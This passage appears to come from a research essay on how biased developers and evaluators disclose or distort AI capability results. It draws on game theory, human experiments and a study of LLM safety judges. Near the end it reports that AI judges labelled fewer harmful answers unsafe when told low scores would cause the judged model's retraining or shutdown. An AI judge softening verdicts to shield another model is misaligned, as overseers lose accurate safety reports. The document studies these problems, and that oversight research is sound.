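If only developers with results below 0.1 publish, the average danger among the others is 0.55, so the regulator assumes 0.55 when a developer is silent. Every developer with a result between 0.1 and 0.55 would then do better by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent developers rises to 0.775, which gives more of them a reason to publish. This continues until only the worst result is unpublished, so the regulator learns every developer's result.

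Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this "unravelling" argument in 1981. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it using the example of students who choose whether to disclose their grades. The argument works because the regulator knows that the developer has a result, that publishing is free, and that the developer would hide only bad news.

The last condition means that a known extreme leaning is better than an unknown one. Suppose half of all evaluators want the danger to look low, half want it to look high, and the regulator can't tell which is which. Those who want it to look low withhold every result above 0.5, and the others withhold every result below 0.5. When an evaluator reports nothing, the regulator's estimate therefore stays at 0.5, and half of all results stay hidden.

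Firms can also stay quiet because they are unsure about their audience, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). For example, a high score on a hacking test might impress investors but worry officials, so a developer who doesn't know whose reaction will matter more may prefer to publish nothing.

### Unreported tests and redacted ones

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts whose disclosure would change their firm's share price but not its earnings. In his model, managers can withhold bad news because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no forecast at all.

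The same thing happens when a regulator doesn't know which tests a developer ran. Let *q* be the probability that the developer never ran a particular test, and suppose it can't prove that it didn't. A developer that did run the test publishes results below some cut-off *c* and withholds the rest. At the cut-off, publishing and silence must leave the regulator with the same estimate:

*c* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*²)/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]

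The right-hand side is the average danger among silent developers, who have either no result or a bad one. The solution is *c* = 1/(1 + √*q*).

| Chance that there was no test | Highest danger published | Share of results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 24% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% |

Even a 1% chance that no test was run lets the developer hide the worst 9% of results. If that chance is 20%, the regulator assigns a danger of 0.69 to the model of any developer that reports nothing. This is too lenient on a model with a measured danger of 0.95 and too harsh on an untested one, whose expected danger is 0.5.

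The regulator still learns a lot. With *q* at 20%, the remaining variance is 0.032, and about half of that is due only to some developers running no test. In cheap talk, where nobody can check the reports, a developer who always wants release would leave the full variance of 0.083, and even an evaluator with a leaning of only 0.1 would leave 0.031. Verifiable evidence therefore makes a developer who always wants release about as informative here as a mildly biased evaluator in cheap talk.

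People can also hide a bad result when everyone knows the test took place, if the test sometimes gives no clear answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't distinguish bad results from inconclusive ones. Capability tests often produce unclear results, so they probably have the same problem.

Redaction is different because the reader knows that the developer has something to disclose. Smith uses a model by Verrecchia for such cases, including firms that redact the contracts they have to file with the US financial regulator. In this model publishing has a cost, for instance because it helps competitors. Suppose the cost is as bad for the developer as a 0.1 increase in the danger that readers perceive. The developer then publishes results below 0.8 and redacts the rest, so a redaction implies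 an average danger of 0.9. If the cost is small and everyone knows it, readers will infer from a redaction that the danger is very high.

However, the reason for a redaction also affects what it implies. If a fifth of passages contain trade secrets that the developer would have to remove anyway, the calculation is the same as for a 20% chance of no test, and the developer can hide any danger above 0.69 among these redactions. But removing a passage because it would help an attacker is some evidence of danger, even when the redaction is completely well-meant, because the better a model is at planning an attack, the more hazardous its transcripts are to publish. Readers would therefore learn more if developers gave the reason for each redaction and someone independent confirmed it.

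Real managers volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that some do so because they want a reputation for openness and others because they fear lawsuits. AI developers also publish alarming findings about their own systems, so they probably do not hide everything they can.

### Choosing the test in advance

An evaluator who must publish every result can still choose the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much an evaluator can gain from this choice if the reader knows exactly what the test is, sees the true result and reasons perfectly.

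Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are safe, and a regulator will release a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the regulator blocks every model. With a perfect test, it releases 300. The developer wants as many releases as possible, so it designs a test that passes all 300 safe models and 3/7 of the 700 dangerous ones, which is another 300. Half of the 600 models that pass are safe, so the regulator releases them all. This is twice as many releases as a perfect test would allow, and the developer achieves it without making a false statement, even though the regulator knows how the developer designed the test.

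The developer can't do better than 600 releases, because at least half of the models the regulator releases must be safe and only 300 are. The developer's best test has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow show to be fairly general. A model that fails is certainly dangerous, because failing a safe model would only waste a possible release. And a pass leaves the regulator exactly undecided, because if it were stronger evidence of safety, the developer could have let through additional dangerous models.

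This test removes 0.28 bits of the regulator's 0.88 bits of uncertainty, but it is no use to a regulator who cares equally about both kinds of mistake. That regulator could block every model and be right about 700 of them. With the test, it would correctly release 300 safe models and block 400 dangerous ones, which is also 700.

A regulator could do much better by demanding stronger evidence. If it committed to releasing only models that were at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer's best test would pass 333 models, of which 33 would be dangerous, and the regulator would be right about 967 models. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that bringing the two sides' interests closer can make a test less informative, since the evaluator needs less evidence to get its way. Even a weak independent check would also help, because a pass leaves the regulator undecided. If the check exposed a fifth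 of the dangerous models that passed, the regulator would correct 60 decisions.

In the opposite case, the evaluator always wants restrictions and the regulator releases models by default. This has the same form as Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants although both know that only 30% are guilty. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the regulator restricts any model that is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. The evaluator designs a test that flags all 300 dangerous models and 300 of the 700 harmless ones. A flagged model is then 50% likely to be dangerous, so the regulator restricts all 600.

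In practice, the developer could get the test it prefers by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities, and the evaluator who wants restrictions could choose proxy tasks that are too easy. Any model that fails even those tasks is certainly harmless.

An evaluator has no reason to test if the regulator will already do what the evaluator wants. When release is the default, a developer gains nothing from evidence that might change the regulator's mind, and the same is true of an evaluator who wants restrictions when restriction is the default. A regulator who wants informative tests should therefore put the burden of proof on whichever side it expects to do the testing.

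When a regulator can choose any level of strictness, an evaluator's extreme leaning may not affect which test it chooses. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist whose ideal policy is *αθ* + (1 − *α*)*K*, where *θ* is the true state of the world and *K* is a fixed extreme position. In the AI case, *θ* is the actual danger, the regulator sets strictness equal to the danger it expects, and the evaluator wants more strictness than that. The evaluator chooses a fully revealing test if *α* is above one half and no test if it is below, however extreme *K* is. Testing can't raise the average strictness, because the regulator's estimates, averaged over the possible results, must equal its estimate before the test. The evaluator's general wish for strictness therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on how much its ideal strictness responds to the actual danger.

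All of this depends on the regulator knowing what the test was. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if it does, letting the evaluator hide results doesn't change the outcome, as long as any results the evaluator reveals are verifiable, because the regulator assumes that a hidden result is unfavorable. They cite medical journals, which publish clinical trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling patients. A similar register for capability tests would have to include how hard the evaluator will try to elicit each ability, since a test with the same name can be strong or weak. Even then, it wouldn't stop developers from trying out tests privately and registering only those whose results they expect to like.

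### Public tests with private results

Readers sometimes know what the test was but can't verify the result. For example, they may know which tasks a developer ran but not be able to check how it graded the transcripts. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, studied this situation, in which the evaluator commits publicly to a test, sees the result privately and can then report anything.

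They found that the most important factor is how the value of each action to each side differs between a dangerous model and a harmless one. This matters more than whether the two sides agree about the best action. A regulator values a ban more, and unrestricted release less, when the model is dangerous. If danger has the opposite effect on the evaluator's payoffs, no test can convey any information, even if the two sides agree completely about what to do with a harmless model.

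In one example, one AI model in five is dangerous. A regulator prefers unrestricted release if the chance of danger is below one third, safeguards if it is between one and two thirds, and a ban if it is higher. Evaluators A and B have the same extreme preferences. They like safeguards best and a ban least whether or not the model is dangerous, perhaps because they are paid to monitor safeguards. They differ only in how danger affects the strength of those preferences.

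| Regulator's action | Value to A if harmless | Value to A if dangerous | Value to B if harmless | Value to B if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ban | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Evaluator A can be informative. It chooses a test that completely clears 70% of models and leaves the other 30% with a two-thirds chance of being dangerous. The regulator is then indifferent between safeguards and a ban for flagged models, and it bans a quarter of them. Because of the risk of a ban, A gains nothing by raising a false alarm about a harmless model. It would get 2 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4, an average of 1, which is also what it gets from unrestricted release. When the test does flag a model, A does better by raising the alarm, which is worth about 1.17 to it, compared with 0.33 for a false reassurance.

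This doesn't work for Evaluator B. With the same test, the regulator would have to ban at least 67% of flagged models to deter B from raising false alarms about harmless ones. But if it banned more than 36%, B would stop reporting real problems. Lyu and Suen's result implies that no other test would help either. B's payoffs could describe a developer whose most dangerous models are also its most profitable, which seems a realistic worry.

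A's private results are also more useful to the regulator than public ones would be. If A had to publish its results, it would choose a weaker test that flagged 60% of models, each with a one-third chance of being dangerous. That chance is just high enough to get safeguards, and the regulator would be no better off than if it had released every model. Lyu and Suen prove more generally that a test with private results can be more informative than one with public results. This isn't a good argument for secrecy because it depends on the regulator banning exactly the right proportion of the models it is undecided about.

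### Advisers who work harder because they disagree

Elicitation takes time and skill, which the theory so far leaves out, and a decision-maker usually can't see how hard an evaluator tried. Che and Kartik (2009) argued in *Opinions as Incentives* that this is a reason for decision-makers to choose advisers who disagree with them.

In their model, the adviser and the decision-maker want the same thing but start with different beliefs. Suppose a regulator expects an AI system's danger to be 0 on an open-ended scale and an adviser expects it to be *µ*. Both beliefs have a variance of 1. The adviser can pay for a search that sometimes yields a measurement, whose error also has a variance of 1. After a measurement *s*, the regulator's estimate is *s*/2 and the adviser's is *s*/2 + *µ*/2, so the measurement halves their disagreement.

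If the result will be public, the value of a measurement to the adviser is

0.5 + 0.75*µ*²

The 0.5 is the benefit of knowing more, and an adviser who agrees with the regulator gets only that. The rest comes from persuasion, because an adviser who disagrees expects the evidence to move the regulator closer to the adviser's own view. With *µ* = 1, a measurement is worth 1.25 to the adviser who disagrees, 2.5 times its value to one who agrees. If the effort of searching rises with the square of the chance of success, the chance of finding something also rises 2.5-fold, for example from 20% to 50%.

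The drawback is that an adviser who can hide results will hide some of them. An adviser who thinks the model is dangerous withholds moderately reassuring measurements but discloses overwhelmingly reassuring ones, because those change its own mind too. The regulator therefore treats silence as slightly reassuring. This gives the adviser another reason to search, since having nothing to report would leave the regulator slightly reassured about a model the adviser thinks is dangerous.

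In this example, the extra effort reduces the regulator's error by more than the concealment increases it. Counting only the persuasion motive, the regulator expects the adviser with *µ* = 1 to withhold about 37% of the measurements it obtains. The regulator's average squared error falls from 1 to 0.80, compared with 0.90 for the like-minded adviser, who searches less and hides nothing. If the disagreeing adviser hid nothing, the error would be 0.75. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better than none if the regulator can choose from a wide enough range of advisers, because a very small disagreement leads to hardly any concealment but already increases the adviser's effort.

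An adviser has a persuasion motive only if it disagrees with the regulator about the facts. If it shares the regulator's expectations but wants stricter rules, it doesn't expect evidence to move the regulator in its favour. On this theory, an evaluator worried about AI searches hard for evidence because it believes that models are dangerous, and one who wants restrictions for some other reason might not make the effort.

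The value of a public measurement to a developer also depends on how its beliefs and interests combine. Suppose a developer wants the regulator to be 1 point more lenient than the facts justify. If it also believes that its model is 1 point safer than the regulator thinks, the measurement is worth 2.25 to it. If it suspects that the model is half a point more dangerous than the regulator thinks, the measurement is worth only 0.19. Developers therefore have the least reason to test when they most suspect a problem, unless the regulator would punish them for having no results.

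### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) made a different case for partisan investigators, one that doesn't require them to hold unusual beliefs. Suppose a regulator can tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for tightening and, independently, evidence for loosening. A search for either costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The regulator leaves the rules alone if it sees both kinds of evidence or neither, and it can pay investigators only according to its final decision.

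A neutral investigator has to be paid for changes in either direction, since otherwise it would search on one side only. One search leads to a change 40% of the time. Two searches raise this to only 48%, because the second may turn up evidence that cancels out the first. Since the second search costs 1 and adds only 8 percentage points, the investigator will do it only if the reward for a change is at least 12.5. At that reward, the regulator pays 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total.

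Two advocates cost the regulator much less than one neutral investigator. One advocate gets a reward if the regulator tightens the rules, and the other gets one if it loosens them. Each earns its reward 24% of the time if it searches and never if it doesn't, so a reward of about 4.2 is enough, and the regulator pays the two advocates a total of 2 on average. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches. The neutral investigator would also be tempted to hide evidence, because if it found evidence on both sides, it could earn the reward by reporting only one.

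Advocates also hide evidence against their own side. If an advocate for loose rules finds a dangerous ability and withholds the result, the regulator has to rely on the other side to find it independently, so equal access to the model is essential. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of competing advocates does not describe a developer with months to examine its model and an outside tester with four days.

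*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones when contracts pay for the information itself, rather than only for decisions. But adding more partisans has diminishing returns, because each expert searches less when others are also searching, as *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows. An expert who stays silent worries less about what the decision-maker will infer when someone else's evidence is likely to correct it.

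### Why reassurance-leaning evaluators elicit weakly

If an evaluator wants a reassuring result, trying harder to elicit a dangerous ability can only make the result worse for them. The extra effort helps them only by making a failure to find the ability more convincing, and only if readers know about the effort.

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 models are safe, and the regulator releases a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. If a dangerous model succeeds at a hazardous task on 10% of attempts and a safe model never does, a model is 49.9% likely to be safe after eight failed attempts and 52.5% likely after nine. If the regulator can see the number of attempts, a developer who wants its models released makes nine and stops. The regulator then releases 571 models, 271 of them dangerous. With 44 attempts, the test would catch 99% of dangerous models, and the regulator would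 release only 307.

Even this arrangement fails if the regulator can't see the number of attempts. If the regulator trusted developers to make nine attempts, each could make only one, and 930 of the 1,000 models would pass. A regulator who foresees this releases none of them. Secrecy therefore hurts developers, which gives them a reason to publish their logs or let an outsider repeat the test. The unravelling argument should apply here too. A developer who made 44 attempts would want to announce it, so a report that omits the number probably describes a weaker effort. This inference is less certain if developers often omit such details for innocent reasons.

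If release is the default, developers don't need to convince anyone, and this pressure largely disappears. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous and tests give no false alarms. If elicitation is thorough enough to catch 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If elicitation catches only 10% of them, the chance is 18%, barely below the 20% without a test. A regulator who sees a pass and thinks both levels of effort are equally likely should put the chance at 11%.

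An evaluator that expects to find danger would keep testing for longer and would gladly publish any dangerous capability it found. It might not report a long series of failures, but the regulator can learn from that silence if it knows that the evaluator tested the model. Suppose the regulator initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and the evaluator's tests catch 99% of dangerous models. If the regulator knows that the evaluator tested the model, silence lowers the chance of danger to 0.25%. If there is only a 50% chance that the evaluator tested it, silence lowers the chance of danger only to 11%. A public record of which evaluators had access to which models, and for how long, would therefore help the regulator learn from an evaluator's silence, even when that evaluator expects to find danger.

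## Experiments with human advisers and paid experts

The theory so far assumes that evaluators exaggerate whenever it benefits them and that regulators know how much to discount what they read. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to play cheap-talk games. The experimenter sets the sender's bias and knows the truth in every round, so they can measure how much information gets through and what receivers do with it. Nobody can measure this for a real capability report, because its readers may never learn how dangerous the model was.

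### What biased senders reveal

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's prediction that a more biased sender conveys less information. According to Blume, Lai and Lim's 2017 survey of these experiments, the sender saw a number from 1 to 4 and could name any number or run of consecutive numbers. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 4, which determined both players' earnings. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds, with new random pairs each time. As the bias grew, messages became less informative and receivers' choices matched the truth less often, although the second effect was weak between neighbouring levels of bias.

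*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; journal version 2006) reports a larger version of the experiment. Its three main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number *s*, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action *a* from 1 to 9 and earned 110 − 10|*s* − *a*|¹·⁴ points. The sender earned 110 − 10|*s* + *d* − *a*|¹·⁴ points, so wanted an action *d* higher than *s*. Both players knew *d*, and no two people played each other more than once.

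The table shows three correlations and the receivers' average earnings. Each cell gives the prediction of the most informative equilibrium before the slash and the actual result after it.

| Bias *d* | Truth and message | Message and action | Truth and action | Receiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
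| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

More bias meant less information, as the theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than they should have in equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more. With *d* = 4, half the width of the scale, theory says that messages should be worthless, and they weren't. (This is a very large bias but not quite an extreme leaning, since a sender who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5, not 9.)

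Receivers did not benefit from the extra information. With *d* = 4, they earned 65.8 points, but they could have earned 71.6 by choosing 5 every time without reading the message. The messages did contain useful information. Cai and Wang report how often each message accompanied each secret number, and a receiver who knew those frequencies could have earned about 77. In two other sessions, where receivers lost fewer points for large errors, they did about as well as if they had ignored the messages.

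Receivers erred mainly by discounting exaggerated messages too little. After a "5", the secret number averaged 3.3, but receivers chose 4.3 on average. After a "9", it averaged 6.0 and they chose 6.6. They were almost exactly right after a "1", choosing 2.8 when the average was 2.9. Sending a "1" went against the sender's interest, so this result supports Calvert's argument that advice against an adviser's known bias is especially convincing. Senders sent "1" in only 31 of 580 rounds, compared with 332 for "9".

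Practice didn't help either. One group played 31 rounds with *d* = 4 and learned the secret number after each. Receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. Regulators get far less feedback, so we have little reason to expect them to learn the right discount from experience alone. But these players met a new partner every round, so they couldn't build a record on anyone, whereas a regulator may read the same evaluator's reports for years.

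The closest laboratory case to a developer who always wants release is a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim describe. Sellers knew whether an asset's quality was low, medium or high and could claim whatever they liked before a buyer made an offer. Every seller wanted a high price, so in theory buyers should ignore the claims and no trade should take place. Buyers often believed the claims anyway and bid more than the assets were worth, so sellers profited at their expense. More trade took place than when sellers couldn't make claims, but mostly because buyers were gullible.

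Receivers can also do much better than theory predicts. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, ran experiments with students in Hong Kong, 80 of whom played a version with one sender and a scale from 0 to 100. Without any report, a receiver's average squared error would be 833. In the best equilibrium, it would be 308 if the sender's bias is 10 points and 608 if it is 20. The actual errors were 134 and 383. Even with a bias of 20 points, the sender's reports removed about 54% of the initial error, twice the reduction in the best equilibrium. It isn't clear why these receivers used the extra information so much better than Cai and Wang's did, and the difference is a reason not to treat either result as typical.

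Frechette (2017) reports that, as expected, senders were more informative and receivers more responsive when senders couldn't forge information. Senders who could commit in advance to a way of reporting revealed more if their messages were unverifiable and less if they were verifiable. This matches the theory, in which an evaluator can avoid full disclosure by choosing a test in advance. Senders also gave more information to receivers who demanded more before acting, which supports the earlier case for a regulator that insists on strong evidence of safety.

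### Why people reveal more than they should

Minozzi and Woon (2025) report in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* that, across 25 years of research, bias reduces the information conveyed, but senders still reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. The two main explanations are that people may dislike lying or may not think far enough ahead. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Truthful AI Advisors* that language models also over-reveal when they play the sender.

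In the second explanation, players try to anticipate each other. Suppose a sender with a bias of 4 sees a 3. A naive sender says "3", while one who expects the receiver to believe the message says "7". A receiver who expects this exaggeration subtracts 4, and a sender who expects the subtraction says "9", the highest number available. In theory this continues until the messages carry no information, but real players stop after a step or two, and at different points, so some information survives. This also explains the costly mistakes, because a receiver who subtracts 4 from an honest "5" ends up at 1. Cai and Wang could fit about three-quarters of their participants into a pattern of this kind.

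Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by having players work in pairs. Teammates wrote down what they expected the other side to do and how they wanted to respond, and read each other's reasons. Each then chose separately, and a computer carried out one of the two choices at random, which gave both a reason to argue honestly for what they thought best. Receivers earned 57.6 points on average, compared with the 50 they would have earned in equilibrium, where they would have learned nothing. Most senders, including the truthful ones, gave the best reply to what they expected receivers to do, though their expectations were often wrong.

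The same people also reported dice rolls for money, with no other player involved. Their honesty about the dice poorly predicted their honesty in the game. Senders behaved similarly whether or not they knew that the round would count towards the receiver's pay, so kindness doesn't seem to explain their truthfulness. Hsieh and Wang (2016) found further support for limited reasoning in *Cheap Talk Games*. When they cut the number of possible secrets from five to three, which makes the game easier to think through, behaviour moved closer to equilibrium.

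Dislike of lying probably still has some effect on what people report. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, saw signs of it in some participants, although others deceived receivers when the two sides' interests didn't conflict. In an eye-tracking experiment that Blume, Lai and Lim discuss, senders' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort.

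Which explanation is right matters for capability reports because professional evaluators have months to consider how readers will interpret a report. They also have much more at stake than Cai and Wang's participants, whose average earnings ranged from $10 to $32 across sessions. If laboratory messages are informative only because students don't fully think through their strategy, professionals' reports may be less informative. A dislike of lying would be more likely to persist at higher stakes, but it restrains people only when they know that what they are writing is false.

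### Two advisers who contradict each other

In theory, consulting two evaluators with opposing biases can work well. In the game that Battaglini and colleagues tested, two senders knew the truth exactly and reported to a receiver at the same time. One sender wanted a higher action than the receiver did, and the other wanted a lower one. Krishna and Morgan had shown that this game has an equilibrium in which the receiver always learns the truth.

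The 120 participants fell far short of it. When senders were biased by 10 points in opposite directions, receivers' average squared error was 94, compared with 134 for a single sender. With biases of 20 points, it was 307 instead of 383. Neither improvement was statistically significant, but with only four independent groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 20% or 30%.

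The two senders exaggerated in opposite directions, and with biases of 20 their messages were on average 75 points apart on a 100-point scale. Some receivers ignored both messages and chose the middle. About 11% of their actions were within half a point of 50, although the true value was that close in only 0.5% of rounds. Battaglini and colleagues call this a confusion effect. A legislator who hears from one evaluator that a model is catastrophic and from another that it is harmless might also ignore both and fall back on what they believed before.

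Players in that experiment knew both biases. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, kept them secret, which is closer to the situation of someone reading AI evaluations. Senders exaggerated from the start, and increasingly so as the rounds went on, until communication broke down. Receivers still did fairly well by averaging the two messages. But averaging works only if the exaggerations roughly cancel out, and a regulator has no guarantee that the evaluators it hears from have equal and opposite biases.

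### Experts who scored the same files for opposite sides

In all these games, senders know the truth and choose whether to distort it. Evaluators more often must form a judgement from ambiguous evidence, and their incentives may affect the judgement itself. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this with working professionals in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. Some American states can keep sexual offenders confined after their sentences end if a court finds them dangerous enough, and both prosecution and defence hire experts to assess the risk.

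The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment in which researchers offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day course on the relevant tests in return for paid consulting. Of these, 108 then scored four case files. The researchers randomly led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Because everyone scored the same files, any consistent difference between the groups had to come from the side they thought they were on.

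Each expert used two instruments. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, they scored 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, many of them traits such as superficial charm or lack of remorse. The Static-99R consists mostly of facts from the record, such as age on release and previous convictions. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave clearly higher scores on the Psychopathy Checklist in three of the four cases, by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. The gaps on the Static-99R were only about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

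Scores on the more subjective instrument probably moved further because experts have more doubtful marks to resolve on it. If an expert can't decide between neighbouring marks on six of the 20 items, choosing the higher mark each time gives a total six points above choosing the lower one, and every mark is defensible. An item such as the offender's age leaves much less room for doubt. Capability evaluations contain both sorts of item. Whether a model's exploit ran is close to a fact in the record, but an expert has to judge how far a model would help a chemist, much as they would judge an offender's remorse.

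A gap of 0.85 standard deviations between the two sides' average scores can decide a case. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off lies midway between the averages, about 66% of the prosecution's experts would put the offender above it, compared with 34% of the defence's. With a gap of 0.3, the figures would be 56% and 44%. But even the larger gap accounts for only about 15% of the variation among experts who scored the same file. The other 85% is disagreement between experts on the same side, which would remain even if a judge corrected perfectly for each expert's side. That correction would also be difficult, because the size of the gap differed from case to case.

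The experiment measures bias, but it can't show which side was closer to the truth, because nobody knew the right score. It also can't show whether courts would have reached worse decisions. In other ways it resembles capability evaluation more than the student games do, because the experts had professional reputations, the evidence was real and the answer was uncertain. The effect may well be larger outside the laboratory. Lawyers can choose experts whose views suit them, which random assignment ruled out, and evaluators who depend on a client for years have more reason to adopt the client's view than people hired for one job.

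The experts may not have known that they were biased. Murrie told Pacific Standard in *Bias in the Court* that the public talks about hired guns, but nobody thinks they are one. This kind of bias can also occur without payment. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) reviewed studies in which learning of a suspect's confession changed how forensic experts interpreted other evidence. One remedy is to keep graders from knowing who commissioned an evaluation, which is feasible for people who only mark transcripts but not for those who negotiate access with the developer.

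### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

One remedy for readers who discount biased advice too little is to tell them about the bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 participants in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly, from a distance, and earned money for guessing each jar's value accurately. Advisers got a closer look and sent each estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. In half of the pairs where the adviser was paid for high guesses, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

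Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a secret conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed to the estimators suggested about $24. Estimators guessed roughly $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, and they marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3. But it also led advisers to add another $4, so the guesses were higher than when the conflict was secret. Estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed than when it was secret, and advisers earned more.

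Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some expected estimators to discount the advice, so they raised their suggestions to compensate, as the evaluator does in cheap-talk theory. Others may have felt that exaggerating was fair once the estimator had been warned. In Lukyanov and Salakhov's result, naming conflicts backfires for a different reason, which is that it protects an expert's reputation for competence.

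This experiment measured both biased advice and worse decisions, but the averages don't show how much information the bias removed from the advice, because readers can correct for an exaggeration if they know its size. The estimators in this experiment knew the direction of the bias but not its size, so they couldn't correct for it. Readers who learn that a developer paid for an evaluation have the same problem.

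Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Advisers in the coin experiment couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have one. They found that many turned it down when they would have to disclose it, so that they could report having none. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could make advice less biased where advisers saw putting the client first as their duty.

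Both conditions could apply to AI evaluators, some of whom can refuse a developer's money, though few can work without its cooperation. The coin advisers lost nothing by adding $4 because they would never meet the estimator again. Evaluators report to the same readers repeatedly, and if one is caught exaggerating, readers may not believe its next report. How much this deters evaluators depends on how often exaggerations are discovered, and those about dangerous capabilities may rarely come to light.

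## Experiments with language models as judges and advisers

The forensic experts scored four files each, but an AI developer may have to grade many thousands of answers, and it often gives that work to another language model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, includes its prompt for a model that judges whether another model's reasoning matches its final answer. In an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, two microbiologists wrote the rubric for an automatic grader, and a research team then revised it while reading the grader's output. Any bias in such a judge affects the scores before a person interprets them. Language models are also easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can show a model the same answer again and change only a sentence or two of its instructions.

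### Judges told what depends on their verdicts

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran this experiment with 1,520 answers to questions from three public test sets. HarmBench and WildGuard contain requests meant to draw out harmful text, and MT-Bench contains ordinary questions. The answers included good ones, refusals, subtly harmful or misleading ones, and openly harmful ones. Three models labelled each answer safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first. All three are well behind today's best models.

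The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. The other three versions each added a short note about the model that had supposedly written the answers. One note said that low scores would lead to retraining, another that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and the third that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. Across the four versions and three judges, the experiment produced 18,240 judgements.

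The table shows the average change from baseline, in percentage points, in the share of HarmBench and WildGuard answers that each judge labelled unsafe. Negative numbers mean the judge was more lenient.

| Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | −2.6 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −2.4 |

These averages come from the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The paper's summary gives larger shifts, from −2.2 to −3.5, but several of those are averages for HarmBench alone.

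Gupta and colleagues report that verdicts became softer or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons. Their detailed results show 46 softer, 10 unchanged and 16 harsher, which makes the correct total 56. Six of the unchanged comparisons could not have become softer, because Qwen had labelled no refusals unsafe at baseline. Others could soften only slightly. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe, and a change in that one verdict accounts for three of the 46 softer comparisons.

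Most of the leniency is in HarmBench, where 30 comparisons became softer and 3 harsher, compared with 16 and 13 in WildGuard. The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe at baseline and 23.3% after the note about deployment. On WildGuard's subtly harmful answers, the same note raised its figure from 34.9% to 37.2%. The paper's significance test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, although each baseline is used in three of them, so one unusually strict baseline would make all three look lenient. The notes probably softened verdicts on HarmBench, but the evidence for a general effect is weaker than the overall count suggests.

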